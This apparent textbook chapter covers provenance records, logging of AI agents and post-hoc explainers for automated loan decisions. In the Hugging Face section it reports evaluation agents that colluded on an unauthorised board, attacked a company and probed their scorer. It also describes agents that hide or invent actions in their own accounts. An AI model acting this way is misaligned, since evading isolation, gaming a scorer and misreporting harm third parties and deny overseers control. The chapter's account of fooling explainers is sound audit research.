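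*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) argued that people who want accountable algorithms should study how data flows between systems as well as the algorithms themselves. Cedar decides with a trained network, but a refusal there also depends on a clerk's typing, a credit bureau's database and the old loans that the network learned from.

### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, publishes a standard model of provenance called PROV. As W3C's *PROV Primer* explains, a PROV record describes the entities and activities that produced an object or otherwise influenced it. The documentation for prov, a Python library for writing such records, gives the standard's definitions of its three building blocks:

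- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a form or a dataset.
- An activity takes place over a period of time and acts on entities or with them. Running a program is an activity.
- An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for what another agent does. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

The "fixed aspects" are useful in a dispute. If the applicant corrects her income after the refusal, Cedar can record the corrected form as a new entity, and the refusal stays linked to the form the network received.

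Links join these items into a graph. Most of them point backwards in time, from a result to its source. Cedar's refusal might look like this:

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | was generated by | Scoring run, 4 March, 10:02 |
| Scoring run | used | Application form (income 28,000) |
| Scoring run | used | Credit report (no default) |
| Scoring run | used | Model, version 3 |
| Scoring run | was associated with | Scoring program |
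| Scoring program | acted on behalf of | Cedar |
| Application form | was attributed to | Clerk |
| Credit report | was attributed to | Credit bureau |
| Model, version 3 | was generated by | Training run, January |
| Training run | used | Cedar's loans, 2019 to 2023 |
| Training run | was associated with | Data scientist |
| Data scientist | acted on behalf of | Cedar's credit risk department |

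To find which data influenced the refusal, an investigator traces it back to the scoring run, which used the form, the credit report and version 3 of the model. She then traces the model back to its training run, which used five years of old loans. Other people's repayment records therefore had some influence on this applicant's refusal.

"Influence" is a weak word here because the graph would be identical whether the network rejected the applicant based on her income or her postcode, both of which are on the form.

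To find who was responsible for the model, the investigator follows the links from version 3 to the training run, then the data scientist, then the credit risk department. These links show who made the model, but somebody else may have approved it or chosen the score below which Cedar refuses a loan. She will find that person only if Cedar recorded that decision as a separate activity. PROV also counts the scoring program as an agent with some responsibility for the scoring run, so she must keep following the links until she reaches a person or body that can answer for the run.

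### Turning the record into answers

Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues tested whether a provenance graph could supply the explanations the GDPR requires (*Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, 2020). In a three-month project with the UK's data protection regulator, they created a fictitious loan company whose model estimates the probability that a borrower will fail to repay. The company automatically rejects applications above 50% and approves those below 20%, and a loan officer decides the rest.

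The team began with the questions that an applicant or the company might ask, and sorted them into thirteen categories. They wrote sample answers for each category and worked out what the record had to contain to support them. To produce an explanation, a query retrieves the relevant part of the graph and a text template turns it into sentences. If an applicant asks whether a machine alone made the decision, the query searches for a review by a person. If it finds one, the explanation gives the officer's staff number and lists the documents the officer used. The answer helps to settle whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies.

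The demonstrator handled eight of the thirteen categories. It could report, for example, where data came from, which types of data the system ignored and who did what. The team left out three categories about fairness and bias because people do not agree on how to define them. The other two concern regular monitoring and the processes behind decisions such as the choice of threshold. People carry these out in meetings, where the software cannot record them. The records therefore help an applicant who wants to know why the limit is 30,000 no more than the rule trace did.

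In one of the paper's examples, an applicant with an income of 90,000 asks for 35,000 to consolidate debts. The model estimates a 35% risk of non-repayment and recommends approval, but the officer who reviews the application rejects it. The provenance graph identifies the officer, the four items the officer used and the review policy that applied, but not why the officer overruled the recommendation. The project simulated its officers, so there was no explanation to record, but a real lender could easily produce a graph with the same omission.

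Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the explanations on applicants and that the model remains a black box. The record establishes only what they call "syntactic usage", meaning that the pipeline received a piece of data, which may or may not have affected the result. Provenance therefore shows which data a system used much better than it shows how the system used them. The Court of Justice later required both kinds of information.

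They also point out that nobody can reliably tell from a record whether a human review was meaningful. Timestamps might help a little, since an officer who spent four seconds on each file probably did not think much about any of them.

The approach works only if the system's builders know in advance which questions people will ask. A follow-up, *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022), builds this into the design process by requiring a data engineer to locate the minimum data needed for each specified explanation. Open Provenance's *Provenance-based Explanations for Automated Decisions* demonstrates the idea online for loans, credit cards and schools.

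### Checking the work against a plan

A PROV graph records what happened, but auditors often also want to know what should have happened. Naja, Markovic and colleagues put both into one knowledge graph in *A Semantic Framework to Support AI System Accountability and Audit*. Their System Accountability Ontology (SAO) has terms for an accountability plan, which lists the steps people must document, and for the trace of what they did. A second ontology, RAInS, adds terms for designing AI systems, such as a dataset specification, a known limitation or a manager's approval.

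Each entry in the trace links to the step in the plan that it fulfils, so a program can look for gaps. For example, if Cedar's plan requires whoever specifies the model to state its limitations too, the program searches the trace for a statement of limitations linked to that step and reports an error if there isn't one. It checks only that the statement exists, so "Limitations: none" would pass.

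The researchers tried the ontologies on the design of a system for classifying medical images. The plan had 19 steps, and the trace listed 16 accountable people. The trace also revealed a real mismatch between the planned system, which was meant to be a finished product, and a borrowed training dataset, whose documentation described it as unsuitable for finished products. An auditor could see this by comparing two entries, then identify who specified the dataset and who approved it.

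Two such entries appear together only if somebody planned to collect them. *Using Knowledge Graphs to Unlock Practical Collection, Integration, and Audit* (Naja, Markovic and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose sensor readings from an accident are lost unless its builders arranged beforehand to save them. The paper extends RAInS from design to implementation and lists 127 questions that people should be able to answer from a record. One is whether the developers followed the specification and, if they did not, how they justified the change. At Cedar, the specification might exclude postcodes from the model. If the finished model includes them, somebody must write down why under the plan, so that an applicant or regulator can dispute the stated reason.

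People had to fill in web forms by hand to create the traces in the medical example, and nobody had yet tested the tool with working developers. According to the original paper, firms may also think a detailed plan reveals too much about their products. The paper does not resolve how to establish whether entries are true.

Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes stricter entry requirements when a language model drafts the grounds of a decision. Software would admit a claim to the official record only if it links to evidence from an approved source or is labelled as an assumption that a person must approve. The software would also look for missing steps and contradictions, and check that the version of the model and the prompt are recorded. This should keep out claims that have no evidence. But the software checks that a link to evidence exists, not that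 the evidence supports the claim, so a payslip from the wrong year might pass. The paper supports the design with worked examples but reports no trial.

### A flight recorder for robots

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", a recorder that continuously stores what the robot's sensors detect and the relevant parts of its internal state. Investigators could then find out how and why the robot caused an accident. The name comes from aviation and has the opposite sense to "black-box model". Winfield also chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7001, whose transparency levels for accident investigators depend on such data.

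If the self-driving car from the earlier example missed the police tape, a good recorder would show investigators that the tape was in the camera's view but the vision system reported a clear road. They would then know to examine the vision system rather than the rules. If the vision system is a trained network, the record would show the network's input and output but not why it missed the tape.

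Winfield and Jirotka considered the recorder necessary for establishing responsibility and earning public trust. In aviation, trained investigators have the authority to take the recorder and read it. A robot manufacturer with sole access to the data could investigate itself and decide what to publish.

### Recording what an agent did

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses a step, runs software tools and uses the results to choose the next step. Its steps are hard to predict, so recording them matters more than it does for a fixed pipeline.

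*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to record the actions of AI agents. It represents each use of a tool as an activity linked to the agent, and each call to a language model as an activity linked to the prompt, the response and details of the model such as its name and provider. These records are in the same graph as those for ordinary programs and data, so an investigator can trace an error across both.

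Their example is a metal 3D printer under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics model simulates several ways to print the next one, a program scores them, and an agent that uses GPT-4o picks one. Each choice feeds into the next, so a bad choice on layer 2 could spoil the layers above it. With the graph, an engineer can trace the bad choice back to the scores, the prompt and the sensor data, and forward to every layer it affected.

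The evaluation consists of five such queries on a workflow that imitates the planned printer. One query, for "the reasoning behind the decision", retrieves the language model's response. Retrieving this text does not show whether it is faithful to what produced the decision. The first version of the software also records only an agent's name and identifier, although the model can represent the versions of the agent's tools.

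### Can anyone recover the reasons from the log?

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, argue that logs of an agent's actions and states generally do not let anyone recover its reasons in a reliable and comparable form. They imagine an agent investigating a database that users cannot reach. The agent checks the program that accepts connections in one run because it is working through every layer of the system in turn, and in another because a code in the error message points to that program. The action and result are the same in both runs, so the log cannot distinguish them.

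It may sometimes be possible to recover the model's purpose from its text, since the text may include its reasons. But the model may leave its purpose out or invent one afterwards, and it will word the same purpose differently from one run to the next. To find out how often an agent changes its plan across a thousand investigations, an analyst would have to compare a thousand loosely written paragraphs.

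Their solution is to make the agent fill in fixed fields at every step:

- Intent is why it chose the action.
- Observation is what it concluded from the result.
- Inference is how this changes what it will do next.

The record also contains each version of the plan, the evidence for the final verdict and the chain of authority under which the agent acted. If Cedar used an agent to examine loan files, a manager could search these fields for every case where the agent requested extra documents "to confirm income".

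This makes the reasons easier to compare but no more likely to be true. As Vispute and Kadam acknowledge, the agent fills in the fields itself and may produce a tidy explanation that had nothing to do with its choice. If the two database runs leave identical traces, only the field labelled "intent" distinguishes them, and an outsider cannot check it independently.

An agent's actions are easier to verify than its reasons. The paper proposes placing separate recorders between the agent and its tools, commands and files, and storing the logs where the agent cannot change them. A program then compares the agent's account with the logs to find actions the agent hid or made up. In one example, an agent reports a search in Montreal when its request specified Ashburn. An auditor can detect that error without knowing the agent's reasons. The paper describes how to evaluate the scheme but does not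 yet report results.

### From a claim back to its evidence

Even a perfect log of a long session can be nearly useless to a reviewer with ten minutes to check one conclusion. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that lets the reviewer start from that conclusion. The tool copies the session's messages, commands and results, and groups them into small pieces of work and then into phases such as inspection, execution and validation. Labelled links connect each claim to the actions and files that support it and to any test that checked it.

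They demonstrated it on two sessions with a coding agent. In one, the agent had to add a function to a Python library to find the shortest path through a network that visits given points in order. The agent checked how the library treats missing points only after its first version had passed its tests. It then added a safeguard and wrote another test. The agent's final message mentioned a single passing test run. A reviewer could learn more about what the tests had established from the graph, which showed that the first run had covered the main behaviour and a later one the safeguard.

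The other session analysed air quality data. The graph linked the reported daily pattern to a plot and tables, and linked those to the script that produced them. It also included a first attempt that had crashed. In both cases the researchers describe what a reviewer could see, but they did not measure whether the tool helps reviewers find more mistakes or find them faster. A firm deciding whether to adopt the tool would want to know this.

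The tool also uses a language model to build its graph. Ordinary software copies the underlying records, but the model groups them and labels which actions "support" which claims, and it can make mistakes. Kim and colleagues therefore call the graph an aid to auditing and keep the original records one click away, though a hurried reviewer may not check them.

### The Hugging Face investigations

Agents' records became evidence in an investigation after an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, on 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had likely carried it out. The agents had been taking part in an evaluation of their cyber-security skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation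 of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration on 26 August.

METR reported that about 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 had joined the attack. The records were good enough to establish roughly how many agents took part and that they had worked together.

METR was more cautious about motive, concluding that the attack seemed to be driven mainly by an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less by an attempt to steal the answers. That caution is appropriate because messages show only what the agents wrote about their aims, and further argument is needed to show that those aims produced their actions.

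In this case, records planned in advance on the assumption that agents were isolated would have had no place for messages between them. OpenAI's finding also came a week after the attack ended, so the records alone did not provide control. Someone with the power to stop the system has to monitor its records while it is running, early enough to intervene.

### Gaps, forgeries and misleading dates

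A missing entry is hard to interpret. If Cedar's log records no human review of a refusal, nobody may have reviewed it, or the officer may have done so on paper. The investigator can rule out a review only if she knows that the system logs every one, which is the closed-world assumption again. Kim and colleagues note that the signals their software tool relies on may also miss some of an agent's actions, so the tool copies the full transcript as well. A second, independent log helps because an event missing from one may appear in the other.

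Somebody may also change the record afterwards. A common protection is to give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If Cedar edits the applicant's income, none of the later fingerprints will match. Cedar could still recalculate them all, so it should regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider, such as its auditor. Neither measure helps if the entry was false when it was written.

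An audit record needs two times for each fact: when it was true and when the system received it. *Composable Trust Infrastructure for Manufacturing Knowledge Graphs* (Chethan, 2026) describes a factory where a bearing overheats at 09:44 and somebody decides at 10:15 to rework an aircraft part. To judge that decision, an investigator has to know whether the temperature reading had reached the system by 10:15. Similarly, suppose a loan applicant defaults in February, Cedar grants her a loan on 4 March, and the credit bureau reports the default on 10 March. If the record has only the date of the default, Cedar will appear to have ignored it. Chethan works for Siemens, which sells factory software, and tested the design on simulated data.

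Even when every entry is correct and none is missing, the system may follow a rule that nobody has declared. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) formally analyses how this happens when a system decides whether two records concern the same thing. For example, Cedar's policy might state that a customer remains the same person if she changes her name, while its software builds customer numbers from surnames. A customer who changed her surname would get a new number and lose her good repayment history. The log would accurately record both numbers. An auditor would discover the problem only by comparing how the policy groups the records with how the software groups them.

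### How much to keep

Huynh and colleagues found that the full provenance graph of a single loan decision was too big to print in their paper, and that most of it would be irrelevant or overwhelming to an applicant. An auditor, however, may need all of it. The sensible solution is to store the full graph and use queries to select what each person sees, as Huynh and colleagues do. The selection also needs checking, since a lender could choose queries that leave out embarrassing details.

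Keeping complete records creates privacy risks. The sample record includes the applicant's job, income, housing, part of her postcode and her credit history. An audit trail that protects her against a wrong decision also creates another copy of her personal data that somebody could leak or misuse, and the GDPR prohibits firms from keeping such data longer than they need it. The officers' names and working times are also personal data.

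Lenders can reduce the risk by keeping sensitive files elsewhere and storing only pointers to them in the graph. Once a lender deletes an application form, however, an investigator can see that the scoring run used it but can't find out whether it contained 28,000 or 82,000. How long to keep the form is more a legal question than an engineering one, because it depends mainly on how long an applicant has to complain.

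### The same graph at Alder and Cedar

Alder could record its refusal in almost the same graph as Cedar, but its scoring run would use version 3 of a written rule instead of version 3 of a model. An investigator who opens Alder's rule file finds the 30,000 threshold, which together with the recorded income explains the refusal, whereas Cedar's model file contains several million numbers.

Provenance records are explicit knowledge, written in a shared vocabulary that people can read and programs can query. They describe the decision process but don't affect its outcome, so a neural network that screens applicants would refuse the same people if nobody kept the records. An organisation can therefore do much of what accountability requires without a readable account of how its network weighs an applicant's income.

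To rerun the case with an income of 30,000, the investigator also needs a record of the exact form and model version. If Cedar has overwritten version 3 with version 4, she can only learn how the new model would have treated the applicant. Vispute and Kadam propose a similar replay for agents, which gives a different model or prompt the recorded results of the original tools. This can show whether another agent would have reached the same verdict from the same evidence, but not why the first agent reached it.

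## Explaining a black-box model after the fact

An investigator who has the applicant's form and the right version of Cedar's network can rerun the refusal with different inputs as often as she likes, but she can't read the network's several million numbers. A post-hoc explainer is a program that makes many such reruns and condenses them into something short. The usual result is a feature attribution, a score for each input that says how much it contributed to the output. The explainer is separate from the network that made the decision, so its account can be wrong. (Language models can also write explanations of their own answers, which have other weaknesses.)

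LIME and SHAP are the best-known explainers. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers found several ways these and similar methods fail. Much of the research since then has been on when people can rely on these methods.

### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". They assumed that a model can be very complicated overall and still behave simply around a single case. To explain Cedar's refusal, LIME would take these steps:

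1. Create several thousand artificial applications by randomly changing the applicant's details.
2. Run the network on each one and record the output.
3. Give each artificial application a weight, which is higher the more closely it resembles the real one.
4. Fit a simple model to these outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, treating errors on the closest applications as the most serious.

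The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. If f is the network and g the simple model, LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the artificial applications z. The closeness weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the real application and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Ω penalises complexity, for instance by forbidding more than ten inputs.

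Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models they could read, each of which used at most ten words to classify a product review. LIME found more than 90% of the words these models used.

The choice of σ can change the explanation completely. Suppose Cedar's network has learned Alder's rule, and an artificial application differs from the real one only in income, which is 30,000 instead of 28,000. If σ is 500, the artificial application's weight is exp(−16), or about one ten-millionth. Almost all the weight then falls on refused applications, and LIME gives income a coefficient near zero. If σ is 5,000, the weight is 0.85, and income gets a large coefficient. Both results are correct, since a rise of a few hundred would not help the applicant and a rise of several thousand would. But unless the lender tells her the size of the neighbourhood, she can't know whether the explanation describes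 small or large changes in income.

### SHAP: dividing up the difference from the average

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which explains a model's output for a single case using Shapley values from game theory. Shapley values divide a joint payoff among players according to how much each one adds on average. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output (the base value).

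SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time and records how each changes the expected output. The change can depend on which inputs came earlier, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The score for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

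The loan rule is small enough to work through by hand. It takes two inputs, whether the applicant earns enough and whether her record is clean, and outputs 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. Suppose each condition is true of half of all applicants, independently of the other.

| What is known about the applicant | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 |
| Her income is too low | 0 |
| Her record is clean | 0.5 |
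| Both | 0 |

If income comes first, it lowers the expected output from 0.25 to 0. If it comes second, it lowers it from 0.5 to 0. Income's score is the average of these two changes, −0.375. The clean record adds 0.25 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is +0.125. The base value and the scores add up to the actual output: 0.25 − 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.

Lundberg and Lee call this last property local accuracy. They also require that a missing input gets a score of zero, and that an input's score does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination of inputs. They proved that only Shapley values meet all three requirements. Critics who analyse models with formal logic object to giving the clean record any score, since it could not have changed the refusal.

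The calculation is much easier for a scorecard, which adds up points. If the inputs are independent, the SHAP score for each input is the applicant's points for it minus the average. In the earlier example of American credit notices, the applicant would get −5 for income, −10 for credit history and −1 for time at address, compared with all applicants. Comparing her points with the average for all applicants is one of the two methods that the official commentary accepts for choosing the principal reasons. So SHAP can produce legally acceptable reasons for an additive scorecard, although a lender could do this subtraction without it.

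The scores are harder to calculate for real models. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample. They also commonly assume that the inputs are independent, and fill in the unknown ones with values from other people's applications. This can create unrealistic applicants, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and SHAP's scores depend partly on the network's outputs for them.

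### How to hide a biased classifier

A dishonest lender can exploit these artificial cases by building a model that behaves well only when an explainer is testing it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how, by combining three parts:

- a biased classifier, which decides by race or gender alone;
- a harmless classifier, which ignores both;
- a detector, trained to distinguish real records from ones that an explainer has altered.

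The combined model uses the biased classifier for real records and the harmless one for altered records. In the table, "fooled" means the harmless feature replaced race or gender as the most important feature in the explanation. The last column gives the share of real test cases in which the model built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the biased classifier.

| Data | Records | Real basis of the decision | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same decision as the biased classifier |
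|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, on reoffending in Florida | 6,172 | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME made the same decision as the biased classifier in every test case. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. The models built to fool it sometimes made different decisions from the biased classifier on real cases, and when the harmless classifier used two features instead of one, the attack removed race from the top of SHAP's feature ranking in only 67% of COMPAS cases.

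In the German data, the harmless feature was the size of repayments relative to income. A lender could therefore have decided by gender alone while LIME attributed most of the lender's decisions to affordability, a reason an applicant would expect.

The attack requires a dishonest lender and a good detector. It worked on LIME only when the detector scored above about 0.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. A model designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor might catch a dishonest lender by using an explainer the lender did not expect.

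Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment with very similar results. They also tried a defence, multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combined score resisted the attacks until the detector's F1 reached about 0.75, then gradually got worse. But they tested it only against models built to fool LIME or SHAP separately. A lender who knew that the auditor would multiply the scores could design a new attack.

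### Explanations that ignored the model

Explanations can also fail even when nobody has manipulated them. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change too. Plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed this test, but two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps when the upper layers were random.

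They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones, yet some methods still produced convincing maps for them. This is partly because such methods act as edge detectors, which outline a bird in a photograph regardless of how the network uses the image. Someone who sees the outline may well conclude that the network has recognised the bird.

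A lender could run the same check by scrambling Cedar's network and explaining the refusal again. If the explanation still cited income, it would not describe how the network works. Passing the check proves much less than failing it, because an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong.

In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on measures such as how many of their top features matched and whether those features had the same order and sign. The methods frequently disagreed, and practitioners usually resolved disagreements with a rule of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

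Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the refused applicant, LIME with a small neighbourhood gives income a score near zero, and SHAP gives it −0.375. The scores measure different things about the same rule, but the applicant's letter will probably include only one of them.

A single method can also give different explanations for nearly identical inputs. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, added slight noise to the inputs of models that classify malnutrition in Madagascar and measured how much the explanations changed. On a scale where 1 means no change, SHAP scored 0.90 and LIME 0.70 for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. For a neural network, SHAP scored 0.69 and LIME 0.74. The study used only 253 records and explained 30 cases, so the exact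 figures may not carry over to lending. It also found that SHAP sometimes gave every input a score of zero when a model was nearly certain of its answer, even though the model's predictions were almost perfect.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that better software will not remove some of these problems. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients, a related method for neural networks. In a complete method, the scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output. In a linear method, each input's score depends only on that input's effect if the model just adds up a separate effect for each input.

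Suppose two networks have income as their only input. Both give the applicant a 40% chance of approval and give applicants a 60% chance on average, so completeness fixes the score for income at −0.2 in both cases. But near her income of 28,000, the first network's output could rise with income while the second's falls, so she can't tell from the score whether earning more would help.

The general theorem makes two assumptions:

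- The input can take a range of values around the applicant's own, and some of the data used for comparison lie outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The model could be any of a rich class, which can behave in the way under study near the applicant and follow simple bent lines elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this.

Suppose somebody tries to tell from the score alone whether the model rises or falls. Let specificity be the chance that she correctly recognises a rising model, and sensitivity the chance that she correctly recognises a falling one, each in the worst case. The theorem states that

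specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who ignores the score and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

This worst-case result shows that misleading pairs of models exist, but not that training on real loans tends to produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the tests, both at finding the direction in which to change an input and at finding whether an input mattered locally. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

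The theorem leaves several possibilities open. Attribution works for linear models, and gradients reliably show the effect of a sufficiently small change. Anyone who can run the model can also test the change that interests them. In one of the paper's examples, the model's output cannot change too abruptly, and about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether ten inputs affect it, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. A lender could usually run its model 20,000 times, but an applicant can't submit that many applications.

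Direct testing also suits the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested in the Austrian phone case. To provide it, Cedar should rerun the application at higher incomes instead of calculating a SHAP score.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for separate inputs can fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. It proposes scoring the group as a whole instead. For a loan decision, that might mean one score for income and rent together, which would be more defensible but would not tell the applicant which of the two to change.

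### When local explanations are informative

More recently, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examined what someone can learn from an explanation that she didn't already know. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, they point out that "you were refused because the system refused you" is perfectly faithful but useless. To exclude such explanations, they take all the models that could have produced the decision and keep those that could also have produced the explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models are less complex as a class than the original set, as measured by how well they can fit random labels, so ruling out a few odd models is not enough.

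Whether an explanation passes depends on what people already know about the model:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | A function whose slope is limited and changes gradually |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, such as "you would have got the loan at 32,000" | Any smooth function | A function whose output can change only at a limited rate |

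Alder's rule is a decision tree with two tests, so SHAP would be informative about it, but anyone can already read the rule. Günther and colleagues suspect that, in general, only functions that are already simple have useful local explanations for every case. The counterfactual row shows the difficulty with complex functions. If nothing limits how Cedar's network behaves between tested points, it might approve the applicant at 32,000 and refuse her at 33,000.

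A lender can make its explanations informative by disclosing more, such as a guarantee that the effect of income stays nearly constant between 25,000 and 35,000. The applicant could use this guarantee to estimate her chances at 30,000, but somebody would have to check it. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that explanations without such additions could satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act, though no court has ruled on this.

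Their test is demanding in one way, because an explanation can fail it and still answer a narrow question correctly. For example, a gradient shows the effect of a tiny change in an input, however complex the network is. This is a better reason for engineers to use gradients than for lenders to put them in refusal letters, because very few applicants want to know what an extra euro of income would do.

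### When the explainer wants a particular answer

In 2022 Sebastian Bordt and colleagues distinguished settings in which everybody wants the truth about a model from those in which people's interests conflict. For example, a lender that explains a refusal wants its decision to stand, while the applicant may want to overturn it. The lender has many choices to make in producing the explanation, including the method, the size of the neighbourhood and the comparison group, and often no choice is clearly correct. It can therefore try several combinations and send the applicant the explanation that suits it best.

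A lender can do this with little effort using the scorecard, because the refused woman's worst factor is either credit history or income, depending on the comparison group. If the lender knows that the credit bureau often makes mistakes, it can choose the comparison group that lets it cite income, and she may never check her credit record. Every number it sends her is correct, and it has not disguised its model as in Slack's experiments.

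Bordt and colleagues concluded that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for many of their proposed legal purposes. Two of these researchers also worked on the 2025 study of informative explanations, so the two papers come from overlapping groups of critics, although the validity of the 2025 theorems depends only on their proofs.

The choices matter less if the applicant does not have to rely on the lender. A regulator could fix the method, settings and comparison group in advance, or run the model itself. A regulator that suspects discrimination also has a reason to measure it directly. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a language model on European human rights cases, with and without a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. At the best-performing setting, the penalty did not consistently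 reduce disparities between groups, but it did make the SHAP explanations less faithful, meaning that the highest-scoring words alone were less able to reproduce the prediction. An auditor who took the changed explanations as a sign of changed fairness would have been mistaken. The result comes from one model and one set of cases, though it held across five training runs.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further and argue that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model reasons fairly. They imagine two loan applicants who are identical except that they belong to different groups. The model approves both but penalises one more heavily for debt, so approval rates would not reveal the difference. This is a good reason not to rely on outcomes alone, but an auditor who can run the model can test for this difference fairly directly.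 She can take matched pairs of applicants, raise both applicants' debt by the same amount, and compare how far their scores fall.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use models they can read from the start. An explanation can't match the model in every case, she pointed out, because then it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong about one person in ten, and someone reading the explanation of their own case can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

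Rudin also disputed the belief that readable models are less accurate. She found that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when data come in tables with meaningful columns. For example, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial product with a secret formula. In 2018, her team entered a competition on explaining credit decisions, run by the scoring company FICO. They submitted a readable model instead of explaining a black box, and reported that it was about as accurate as the black boxes they had tried.

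This is strong evidence for lending, which mostly uses tables of this kind. It is weaker for images and text, where the best models are very complex. Lundberg and Lee designed SHAP for cases where complex models are the most accurate, and such cases exist. A lender can check whether it faces one by training both kinds of model on its own data. If the black box is one percentage point more accurate, the readable model makes 100 more mistakes on 10,000 applications, some of which would be wrongful refusals. Following Rudin's advice would then hurt some applicants as well as the lender.

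Even with a readable model, people can follow a rule without learning why anyone adopted it, as the expert systems of the 1970s showed.

The other common reply is that post-hoc explanations help developers find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It got 94% of the test posts right, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. On a new set of web pages its accuracy fell to 57%. A version trained without many of these misleading words scored 89% on the original test and 69% on the new pages, so developers who looked only at the original test would have picked the classifier that did worse on new pages.

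In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used only 20 photographs, and every wolf in them had snow behind it. They showed the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

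A wrong explanation does less harm in debugging than in a refusal letter. A developer who suspects that snow matters can test the idea on a photograph of a husky in snow, and a false lead wastes an afternoon. She also has no reason to choose a flattering explanation. But an explainer whose output doesn't depend on the model will still mislead her, and Günther and colleagues note that even debugging with these methods has proved difficult. Rudin's argument concerns the model that a lender ends up using, so she could accept that LIME is useful for debugging and still object to its use in a refusal letter.

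### Why a score is not yet a reason

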